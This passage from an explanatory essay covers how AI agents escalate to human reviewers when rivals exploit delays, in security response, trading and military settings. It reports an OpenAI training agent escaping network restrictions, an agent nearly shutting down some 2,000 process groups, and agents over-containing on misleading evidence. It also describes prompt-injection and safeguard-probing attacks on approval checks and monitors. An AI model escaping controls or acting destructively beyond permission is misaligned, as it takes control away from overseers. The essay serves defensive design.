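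The conditions can partly make up for one another. An agent that can only block downloads for ten minutes may not need a later review of every case. But if an agent can take down the order system, even a thorough review the next morning will not recover the day's lost sales.

### Can urgency swallow the rule?

An exception for urgent cases can come to cover more cases even if nobody rewrites it. Suppose a company lets its agent isolate a server without asking whenever an intruder would probably reach a second machine before the human reviewer answered, which takes 30 minutes. At the average breakout time for 2024, the intruder had a 46% chance of getting there first, so the agent would have had to ask. That chance rose to 64% at the 2025 average, so the agent could have acted without asking.

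Because the condition compares the rival's speed with the reviewer's, the company can also widen the exception by cutting review staff. At the 2025 breakout time, an intruder has a 29% chance of beating a reviewer who takes ten minutes, so the agent must ask. If the company saves money by letting reviews take 30 minutes, the agent no longer has to ask.

Exceptions grow through amendments too. In 2012, the weapons directive exempted supervised systems that defended crewed sites and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The 2023 edition added systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, for the practical reason that these have nobody on board to defend them. But the new exemption is not limited to those kinds of attack, and it applies even when no human life is at risk. Vague terms make such growth harder to challenge, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new edition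 for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as before.

Defenders of these exceptions reply that a rule nobody can follow is worse. The article in The Cipher Brief argues that if reviewers approve decisions they have no time to understand, the agent becomes slower but no safer. It cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, relied on a system called Lavender for target lists they could not properly check.

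The article's second example involves no race. The Pentagon restricts foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft, which used engineers in China to maintain government cloud systems, paid American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes for them. According to ProPublica's reporting, which the article cites, the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. This shows how an approval step can become meaningless, but it doesn't support an exception for urgency, because more skilled escorts could have done the job properly.

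The reply is convincing when no realistic improvement would give a human enough time, as with cancelling a stale stock quote or shooting down 20 drones in a minute. It is much less convincing when the reviewer is slow because the company has too few staff or sends requests without evidence. The Cipher Brief's article itself suggests either narrowing the system's task until people can really review it, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly. Trading regulators have taken the second approach.

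An exception is easier to contain if its limits don't depend on how fast anyone acts. The EU's police rule has a 24-hour deadline, RTS 6 confines an override to a specific trade, and OpenAI's timer makes an agent stop unless a human renews its permission. The directive sets no comparable limit on the Pentagon's urgent waiver, although reports to Congress must now include the waiver's expected duration.

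Later review also needs staff, some of whom should have no stake in the answer. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That office doesn't decide the senior weapons reviews, so its staffing shortage is only indirect evidence about them. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

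Outsiders have little information to judge whether the exceptions are growing. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The newer reports to Congress cover waivers, but weapons under the directive's standing exemptions don't need one.

A company can monitor its exceptions by recording how often its agent acts without asking, and why. If the share rises from 2% of cases to 30% in a year, managers can find out whether intruders have become faster or reviewers slower. They may approve a wider exception if intruders are faster, or hire another analyst if reviewers are slower.

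## How can escalation be built so that rivals gain nothing by timing?

A rival gains nothing by timing an intrusion if it does no better at 3 a.m. than at noon, and no better after forty false alarms than after none. No single rule achieves this. There are eight main design choices, and most of them close one gap but open a smaller one elsewhere.

### Permission given in advance

An agent that already has permission can act while everyone is asleep. Pre-authorisation works best when it specifies an action, a scope and a condition. In the login case, the company could let its agent isolate laptops (the action), at most three an hour (the scope), when an account logs in from a new country and then runs an unfamiliar program (the condition).

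In AFCEA's *The Intent Architect*, a prize-winning opinion essay, the journalist David Geer proposes a looser approach, in which the agent has instructions to keep core services running 99.9% of the time and to instantly isolate any machine from which an intruder seems to be spreading. These instructions can conflict. The first allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If an intruder seemed to be spreading from the order server, isolating it for an hour would break the first instruction, and leaving it connected would break the second. The agent would have to choose which instruction to break, although that is the decision that most needs a human.

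Software that has to work out its response from scratch can be as slow as the 20-minute wait for approval that Geer calls an eternity. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) tested a language-model agent that compared possible responses before acting. The agent took 20 minutes on average to plan five actions. Much of the speed of pre-authorisation therefore comes from choosing the response beforehand.

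People often make standing permissions too broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which permits almost anything, and auto mode ignores rules that broad. A permission can also be too narrow. At Hugging Face, for example, permission to isolate a single machine would have been too narrow. And a thief who learns the condition can avoid it by connecting through a computer in the accountant's country.

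### Holding actions

A holding action limits what a rival can do during the pause, whenever the pause happens. A market maker's agent can withdraw its quotes, a payments agent can freeze a transfer to a new bank account, and a security agent can isolate one machine. The agent will sometimes be wrong, so a mistaken holding action has to do little harm.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured automatic containment in a simulation with 73 attacks over two days. In one arrangement, a human reviewed every alert. In another, a language model immediately isolated the suspect machine or account when the model was at least 80% confident of an attack. It closed alerts it classified as harmless and sent the rest to a human.

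| | Human reviews every alert | Software isolates and closes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The software took 16 containment actions a day, and 2 of them hit innocent targets, such as an engineer who was working on an incident. At the earlier figure of $500 for isolating a laptop by mistake, the two mistakes would cost $1,000 a day. If both hit the order server instead, they would cost $400,000.

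Raising the threshold to 95% confidence still left 1.3 mistakes in 14 actions a day, an error rate of about 9%, although 95% confidence suggests 5% at most. Two days of data are too few to settle the exact rate, but a confidence threshold clearly isn't the same as an error rate. The same caution applies to Microsoft's automatic containment, which Cyber Security News reports acts only above 99.99% confidence. Microsoft also quotes a customer, QNET, whose device the software isolated almost immediately during an attack, but this is one success that Microsoft chose to publish.

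People affected by a holding action may undo it. During the tests in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), users turned machines back on after the defending agent turned them off. An employee with a deadline might do the same, so the agent should tell her why her laptop is offline and whom to call.

An agent in a hurry can also do too much. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide that gives top marks for immediate containment but deducts them for needless damage. One of its bad examples is an agent that deletes a whole folder of system programs to remove one infected program.

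### Stopping alone, restarting with permission

A company can let software stop or narrow an activity by itself, but require a human to restart or widen it. A rival that invents an urgent reason, or waits until the reviewer is asleep, gets no extra access. European trading rules already require a human to restart algorithms that have been stopped this way.

In the containment simulation, the software could both contain attacks and close alerts. It contained about half as many attacks as the human because some of the alerts it closed were real attacks. If the company kept the 16 automatic actions a day and sent all the other alerts to a human, the human would still have roughly 60 reviews a day, down from 76. Most of the time saved came from closing alerts, so the company can't keep that saving without accepting missed attacks, unless the software becomes more accurate.

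The stop also has to work. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timing from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The three minutes a human took to respond explain very little of the delay.

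In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a much faster mechanism, a central system that can stop any research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those 35 seconds don't include the time before the decision. If staff in September had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the mechanism had worked this fast, the agent would still have been online for nearly 16 minutes. Faster detection would now save more time than a faster stop.

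Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This defeats a rival who disables the controls to keep an agent running, but it helps one who only wants to interrupt the work. Requiring a human to restart the system has a similar drawback, because a rival who triggers a stop at 3 a.m. may keep it down until someone wakes up.

### What happens when nobody answers

What a rival gains when no human answers depends on the default action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes pausing the default. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Confusing the reviewers therefore doesn't help an escaping agent, because doubt leads to a pause.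 But the rule still depends on people acting on it and on controls that work. OpenAI published it in August, a month before the run that took two and a half hours to stop.

Choosing a default is harder when a thief would want the accountant's account left open and a saboteur would want it locked. The table uses invented losses for a night when nobody answers. The last column also applies when the visitor really is the accountant.

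| Default action | Loss if a thief logged in | Loss if the block is a mistake or a saboteur's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the account open | $50,000 | $0 |
| Lock the account | $0 | $8,000 |
| Block downloads and payments only | $2,000 | $500 |

If one alarm in five is real, the partial block costs $800 on average, compared with $6,400 for locking the account and $10,000 for leaving it open. It costs at most $2,000, so neither kind of rival gains much by arranging for the analyst to be late. The block has to stay in place until a human lifts it, because a thief could wait out a block that expired after an hour.

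A rival can gain as much from a late answer as from no answer if the situation has changed since the agent asked. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard against this for agents that use a web browser. Each approval covers one exact action, and the browser checks the action again just before carrying it out. If a web page has changed the recipient of a payment while the user was reading, the approval no longer counts, and the browser refuses any action without a valid approval.

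The card also takes its description from the pending action. Otherwise an attacker who controls the web page can influence the description to hide the dangerous part, and get the user to approve an action other than the one described. In 24 test scenarios, which included legitimate tasks, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. A program stood in for the user, so the test doesn't show how carefully a tired person would read the card.

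### Protecting the reviewer's time

The factory's engineer could handle 12 requests an hour, and five false ones on top of her usual six raised her average response time from 10 minutes to 60. Priority classes would protect urgent requests from most of this delay. Suppose two of her usual requests each hour are urgent, and she always drops other work to deal with them. Her average response time for urgent requests is then 6 minutes, however many routine requests a rival adds. If the rival can make all five false requests look urgent, that average rises to 12 minutes, still far below 60.

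The company can also limit how many requests one source may send. If each source can add only one an hour, a rival who controls a single laptop can raise the engineer's overall average only to 12 minutes, and would need five laptops to raise it to an hour. The agent should combine the extra alarms into one request, with the most serious at the top. If it discarded them, the rival could use up a laptop's allowance on something trivial and then attack from that laptop unnoticed.

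Neither measure helps if nobody is on duty. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A small company may have to share reviewers with other companies or hire a service whose staff work in several time zones. These reviewers know the company less well and may not realise, for example, that its accountant never travels in March.

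### Keeping the rival guessing

A rival that learns a fixed escalation threshold can stay just below it. Suppose an agent pays invoices below $10,000 without asking a human. A fraudster who finds this out will send invoices for $9,900. If the agent also sends one in ten of the smaller invoices, chosen at random, to a human, there is an 88% chance that a human sees at least one of 20 fraudulent invoices. However, a tenth of the small invoices from honest suppliers will also be delayed.

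Varying the time-out works in a similar way. If the agent waits anywhere from 5 to 15 minutes before locking an account, a thief can't plan to the minute. But if the account stays open when no human replies, any length of time-out would suit the thief.

Randomness makes the agent harder to hold to account. If it asked about an alarm on Tuesday and ignored the same alarm on Wednesday, a manager can't tell whether the cause was a fault or chance. A supplier who was paid late will also want a better explanation than chance. The company can publish the share of cases it picks at random and record every draw, so that an auditor can check that nobody chose them by hand.

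Some rules work even when everyone knows them. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so knowing this doesn't help a thief choose when to try. Scerri and colleagues gave the Electric Elves a similar safeguard by letting users forbid their agents from taking particular actions, whatever the planner calculated.

### An automated first check

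An automated check can handle the easy cases so that reviewers aren't overwhelmed. Auto mode does this for Claude Code's commands. OpenAI monitors its own models in several stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run those models.

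Rivals can exploit the rule that decides when a check hands cases back to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This is sensible because repeated blocks suggest that something is wrong. But a rival that could provoke three blocks in a row, perhaps with instructions hidden in a web page, could bring the pauses back whenever it liked. An agent with competitors might do better to suspend only the task that caused the blocks and continue the others.

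An attacker can also practise against a check until something gets through. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more context, such as whether an agent's code repository is public. On a fresh set of attacks, the updated check caught about half of those the earlier version missed. Defenders have to repeat this testing and repair for as long as attacks continue.

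### Review afterwards, with the power to reverse

Prompt review limits how long a wrong automatic action lasts. Microsoft is previewing automatic isolation in its security product Defender. *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, from trackr.live, notes that a security operator with the right role can undo every action, but describes the more likely problem as a user who can't reach anyone for 90 minutes after a mistake. A company therefore needs a deadline for the review as well as a way to undo the action.

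Spotting a mistake does not help if the agents lack the authority to correct it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated security incident in which an AI agent, covering for the team's lead, isolated the wrong machine. A second agent identified the right one and objected. The first replied that it could not authorise a change of target, and the final record still listed the wrong machine.

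A review can also improve the rules. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that contains an incident, repairs the damage and then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. A human should check such rules before they take effect, because a rival could stage an incident to get a useful action banned.

Restoring an isolated account widens access, so it needs protection too. A thief may call the analyst, claim to be the accountant and ask for the account back. The analyst should hang up and call the accountant at the number in the company's records.

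### Sunday, 3 a.m.

Suppose the company combines these choices. A thief has logged in with the accountant's password and is trying to reach the file server and the order server. The agent works under these rules:

| Part of the procedure | Setting for Sunday night |
|---|---|
| Does alone | Ends sessions; isolates the file server and up to three laptops an hour; shuts down any server that starts encrypting files in bulk |
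| Asks first | Before isolating the order server or a fourth laptop |
| Never does | Restores access, or disables the two emergency accounts |
| Evidence it needs | Two signals, at least one from a system that the suspect machine can't alter |
| Holding action | Cuts the order server's links to most other machines, while customers can still order |
| Time-out | 5 minutes for the first analyst, then 10 for the second |
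| Default action | Keeps the holding action in place and calls the duty manager |
| Review afterwards | Within 30 minutes, by an analyst who can restore access |

On a weekday, the agent would have to ask before isolating the file server, because a whole office would lose access to its files. It wouldn't have to ask at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when a mistake might spoil a backup. The thief chose that hour because nobody is watching, but isolation also does little harm then because nobody is working.

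The order server is different because customers use it all night. The next table shows the chance that the thief moves on from that server before an analyst answers. The thief again needs 29 minutes on average. The holding action makes a move one-fifth as likely in any given minute, the same effect the deposit had in the factory example.

| Arrangement | Weekday, answer in 5 minutes | Sunday at 3 a.m. |
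|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait (35 minutes on Sunday) | 16% | 70% |
| Ask, with the holding action (35 minutes) | 3% | 21% |
| Add a second analyst (15 minutes) | 3% | 10% |

The holding action cuts the advantage a thief gains by choosing Sunday from 54 percentage points to about 6. It also raises the longest worthwhile wait for an answer about this server from 47 minutes to nearly four hours, provided the action itself costs little. These results depend on how much the holding action slows an intruder, which the company can test by running the same mock attack on a weekday afternoon and on a Sunday night.

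The thief gains little from a flood of false alarms. Forty alarms from the accountant's laptop reach the analyst as one request, and the agent has probably isolated the laptop by then. The request about the order server still goes to the front of the queue.

Silence doesn't help the thief much either, because the holding action stays in place until someone lifts it. The thief could add a fake trip to the accountant's calendar to make the foreign login look innocent. The analyst may then take longer to decide, but the thief stays cut off in the meantime.

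If the thief calls and claims to need the account for an urgent filing, the agent can't restore access, and the analyst calls the accountant back on her usual number. But if the accountant is abroad with a dead phone, the rule keeps her locked out, and she may miss her deadline.

### When the rival wants the isolation

A saboteur may prefer an agent that acts quickly. If the agent isolates machines on its own, the saboteur can fake the signs of an intrusion and let the company's defences cause the outage. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a similar warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, whose research paper found that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the new function to disable all user accounts.

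AI agents may be easy to provoke. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models as incident responders in simulated attacks with misleading evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contained something it shouldn't have in 33 of 40 incidents. It had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. When the models acted, they identified the real threat, so they mainly lacked restraint. Newer models may do better, but this result supports making trusted evidence a technical requirement instead of leaving it to the agent's judgement. Microsoft's software likewise combines signals from devices, logins, email and other sources before it acts.

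Limiting what the agent can isolate also helps. The Defender preview isolates only employees' workstations, not servers or the machines that control logins, according to trackr.live. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes more selective containment for critical systems that takes a device's role into account. The order server's holding action follows the same idea.

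The cap of three laptops an hour limits the damage further. If a saboteur plants signs of an intrusion on all 400 company laptops, an agent without a cap could do $200,000 of damage, at $500 a laptop. With the cap, it does $1,500 in the first hour, and a request to isolate the other 397 should make the analyst suspicious. Caps also limit honest mistakes. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of Anthropic's own agents from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs.

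However, the cap also helps genuine attacks that spread quickly. If a worm infects 50 laptops in ten minutes, the agent isolates three and has to ask a human about the other 47. Above the cap, the agent could use a milder measure, such as blocking connections between laptops. Few employees need those connections, so a saboteur who triggered the block would cause little disruption.

Saboteurs gain very little from the permission to shut down a server that is encrypting files, because an intruder who can make the order server encrypt its files can already put it out of action.

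The agent can't disable the two emergency accounts, so someone can still log in and restore the others if a saboteur gets many accounts disabled. This makes the emergency accounts an obvious target, so the company should keep their passwords offline and set an alarm that wakes both analysts whenever either account is used.

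## Can the contest be changed so that asking costs little?

A better escalation procedure does not slow the rival down. In some contests, though, both sides would be better off if neither raced, but a side that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

Suppose two identical factories, A and B, want the same second-hand machine. As in the earlier race, the machine is worth $100,000 on average to a factory that asks its engineer first and $70,000 to one that buys at once. If both ask, or both buy at once, each has an even chance of getting the machine. If only one asks, the other always gets it. Each cell shows A's average gain and then B's, in thousands of dollars.

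| | B asks | B buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **A buys at once** | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

A does better by buying at once, whether B asks (70 against 50) or buys at once (35 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both stop asking and each ends up with 35, although each would have had 50 if both had asked. Trading firms that pay for speed are in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma.

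### When haste doesn't pay

The dilemma depends on how much a mistake costs. In this example, a machine that doesn't fit costs the factory $150,000. The table shows what happens when a mistake costs other amounts.

| Loss from a machine that doesn't fit | Best choice for each factory |
|---|---|
| Below $250,000 | Buy at once, whatever the rival does |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | Ask if the rival asks, buy at once if it doesn't |
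| Above $500,000 | Ask, whatever the rival does |

A rule that makes hasty buyers pay more for their mistakes can end the race without slowing anyone down. But if the seller had to take back unsuitable machines at its own expense, a factory would have no reason to ask its engineer.

Acting first may also gain an agent little. If the seller has two such machines, each factory can get one, so asking is worth 100, compared with 70 for acting at once, whatever the rival does.

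Even in the original dilemma, two factories that race repeatedly could each keep asking as long as the other does. A factory that breaks this arrangement gains 20 once but loses 15 in every later race, so breaking it isn't worthwhile if the chance of another race is always above 57%. But a factory that loses a race can't easily tell whether its rival skipped the engineer or has a quicker one. Competition law may also forbid such a deal between rivals.

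The seller can end the race more simply by collecting offers until Friday and taking the best one. Both factories then have time to ask. But they also have to compete on price and may bid away much of their profit, so the seller has more reason to like this rule than they do.

### Selling in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed something similar for stock exchanges. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It then processes them together, and all trades happen at the same price.

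The market maker is offering 100 shares at $100.10 when news makes them worth $101 each. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest sniper buys them and gains $90. If the exchange instead runs batch auctions every 100 milliseconds and the news arrives 40 milliseconds into an interval, the market maker's program has 60 milliseconds to cancel the offer, far more than it needs. A sniper who is 46 microseconds faster, the median winning margin in London, benefits only if the news arrives in the last 46 microseconds or so of the interval, which would happen about once in 2,200 times.

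If the offer is still there when the interval ends, the snipers have to outbid each other. Say three of them want the 100 shares and bid $100.60, $100.90 and $100.95. The price has to be at least $100.90, because at any lower price, at least two of them would be entitled to the shares. So the market maker loses at most $10 instead of $90.

This gives some protection even to a firm whose agent asks a human before cancelling, if at least two bidders know the new price. But it doesn't give the human time to take part, because the exchange would hold 6,000 auctions during a ten-minute pause. A 2013 draft by Budish and colleagues suggested intervals of one second, which is still too short for a human to read a request. Budish (2016) mentioned 100 or 10 milliseconds.

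Ten-minute intervals would suit reviewers better, but investors would have to wait that long to trade, without knowing the price. Many exchanges hold a longer auction at the start of the day and another at the end. A pension fund's agent can ask for approval at lunchtime and send its order to the closing auction.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the microsecond races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, which is what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. In the 2015 London data, race profits came to 0.53 pence for every £100 traded outside races, and investors paid an average spread of just over 3 pence per £100. On a £10,000 trade, the saving would be about 53 pence. This estimate has not been tested in a trial, and investors would save this much only if market makers passed on everything they saved.

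Budish and colleagues also told the American futures regulator that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. That is plausible but harder to quantify. Batching has not spread widely. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Speed bumps

A *speed bump* is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders. The best-known example is at the American exchange IEX, which sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre long enough to delay them by 350 microseconds.

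Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins a race. A sniper's order that enters the coil 46 microseconds ahead of a cancellation also comes out 46 microseconds ahead. IEX's delay mainly protects *pegged* orders, whose prices follow the wider market. The exchange's own computers update those prices without going through the coil, so they can finish before the sniper's order arrives.

To protect ordinary quotes, an exchange has to delay the orders that take them and let cancellations through at once. A head start of 350 microseconds would win most of the London races. The objection is that quotes become less dependable, because an investor who sends an order to buy at $100.10 may find that the seller withdrew the offer while the exchange was holding the order.

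Canada's Alpha exchange began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds in 2015, but let market makers post and cancel certain quotes immediately. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market for people who took quotes, but *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that costs across the market had changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate.

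Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about what to do. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 but rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only orders that take quotes.

### Halts give people minutes

Stopping the whole market is the only one of these measures that gives a reviewer time to think. American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. They do so again if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. They also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too fast.

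| Measure | Length | Time for a human to approve an order? |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's speed bump | 350 microseconds | No |
| Alpha's speed bump | 1 to 3 milliseconds | No |
| Batch auction (2015 proposal) | 0.1 seconds | No |
| Futures halt in the 2010 flash crash | 5 seconds | No |
| Pause in a single American share | 5 minutes | Sometimes |
| Halt in all American shares | 15 minutes or longer | Yes |

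During a market-wide halt, an agent can ask a human what to do next without falling behind its rivals on the exchange, because they can't trade there either. Firms that paused alone in the flash crash didn't have this protection. But halts are too rare to help with everyday approvals. The American market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, after more than 20 years without a halt.

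Halts can also worsen a sell-off if traders expect them. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. Anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the first limit, and once trading resumed, the second limit was only two percentage points away. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

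### Could automated forces start a "flash war"?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, applies the lesson of flash crashes to war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how armed forces could automate to keep up with each other until their systems interact too fast for people to control. He calls the possible result a *flash war*.

Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait. One drone jams a radar, the other side's defences treat this as the start of an attack and fire, and the first side's drones fire back. If each response takes two seconds, there is time for 300 of them in the ten minutes a leader might need to find out what is going on, so the battle would be over before the leader could decide what to do.

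No flash war has happened, and the comparison with markets has limits. Shares can change hands in microseconds, but ships and troops take hours or days to move, so an automated clash might stay small unless leaders chose to widen it. People can also escalate quickly with little help from machines. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which soon included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. That conflict lasted days, though, which is long enough for the two sides to telephone each other.

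War is more dangerous than trading in one respect, because no referee can stop both armies at once the way an exchange can stop all its traders.

However, a state that starts a war by mistake suffers badly for it. This may put states in the middle row of the table about costly mistakes, where each side prefers to ask as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a related argument, Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to approving a single shot, which is a different decision made in much less time.

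A country can also make its own pauses less risky without any agreement. If some of its nuclear missiles are on submarines that an enemy can't find, it doesn't have to launch on the first warning for fear of losing them all. Its leaders can wait to learn whether the warning is real, because they will still be able to respond if it is.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, and according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, an official Chinese summary echoed it.

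China and the United States agreed on ways to talk to each other when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list from China's state news agency, includes a regular dialogue about AI, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the two militaries' intention to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A working channel could help leaders find out whether an attack was deliberate, though none of these measures requires a human to approve anything.

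Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions.

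| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Written statement by the White House, echoed by China |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Written list |
| November 2026 | AI stays under human control | Xi's words in China's written account |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |

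Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. The narrower version would not stop the drones in the strait from shooting at each other, because nobody had launched a major operation when the shooting began. "Involved" could mean that a commander approves each attack or that one watches a screen. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

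Differing definitions also complicate a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is in use. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The Pentagon's broader definition includes weapons that an operator can still stop. A ban could therefore cover hundreds of systems under the Pentagon's definition but almost none under China's.

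Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than in most other areas of AI or arms control. That seems reasonable, since leaders make very few nuclear decisions and neither side wants a machine to make one. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An enforceable worldwide rule on AI looks even further away. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

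### How could anyone check?

Satellites can't photograph a human approval step the way they can missile silos. The step may be a single setting in a weapon's software, which an officer could change on the first day of a war. Inspectors would need to see that software and the orders that go with it, and few countries would show those to a rival.

Response times can rule out human review but can't confirm it. If a battery fires two seconds after a drone appears, no human has considered that particular shot. If it fires after ten minutes, a human may have approved it, or the software may have waited. Even real approval can provide little protection, as with the testers who let through 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

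Rivals can agree more easily on things that both sides can observe. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Crews could see whether the other side complied.

A minimum distance for armed drones could work the same way. A drone that flies at 200 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover 40 kilometres. If both sides kept such drones at least 40 kilometres from each other's ships, a commander who needed ten minutes to decide would have enough time, and each side could check the distance by radar. The same rule would give the commander less than three minutes against a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour. It also wouldn't bind countries that hadn't signed. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*,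 Scharre asks what constraints Russia, as well as the United States and China, might accept.

### Why this works on an exchange but not with thieves

An exchange can slow its members' trading without having to trust them, because every order passes through its computers and it can hold them all until the end of the interval. It also knows who sent each order, and it can fine or expel a firm that breaks the rules. Firms accept this because they want to keep trading there.

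Ransomware criminals have made no agreement, and the threat of expulsion from a company's network doesn't deter them because they aren't allowed there anyway. They also don't face the factories' dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both asked. A thief gains nothing from everyone waiting for approval, so no promise of restraint by the company would give the thief a reason to slow down.

The company can still set the rules inside its own systems, which the thief has to use. Suppose an office worker rarely opens more than 200 customer records an hour, and the database limits every account to 1,000 an hour. A thief with the accountant's password can then copy fewer than 600 records in the 35 minutes before an analyst answers, even if the company has a million. The limit always applies, so it works before anyone notices the thief.

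Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives them time to ask the customer, and to ask again after a weekend. The holds occasionally inconvenience honest customers by making their transfers late, just as having to request the full customer list in advance would inconvenience an employee who needs it.
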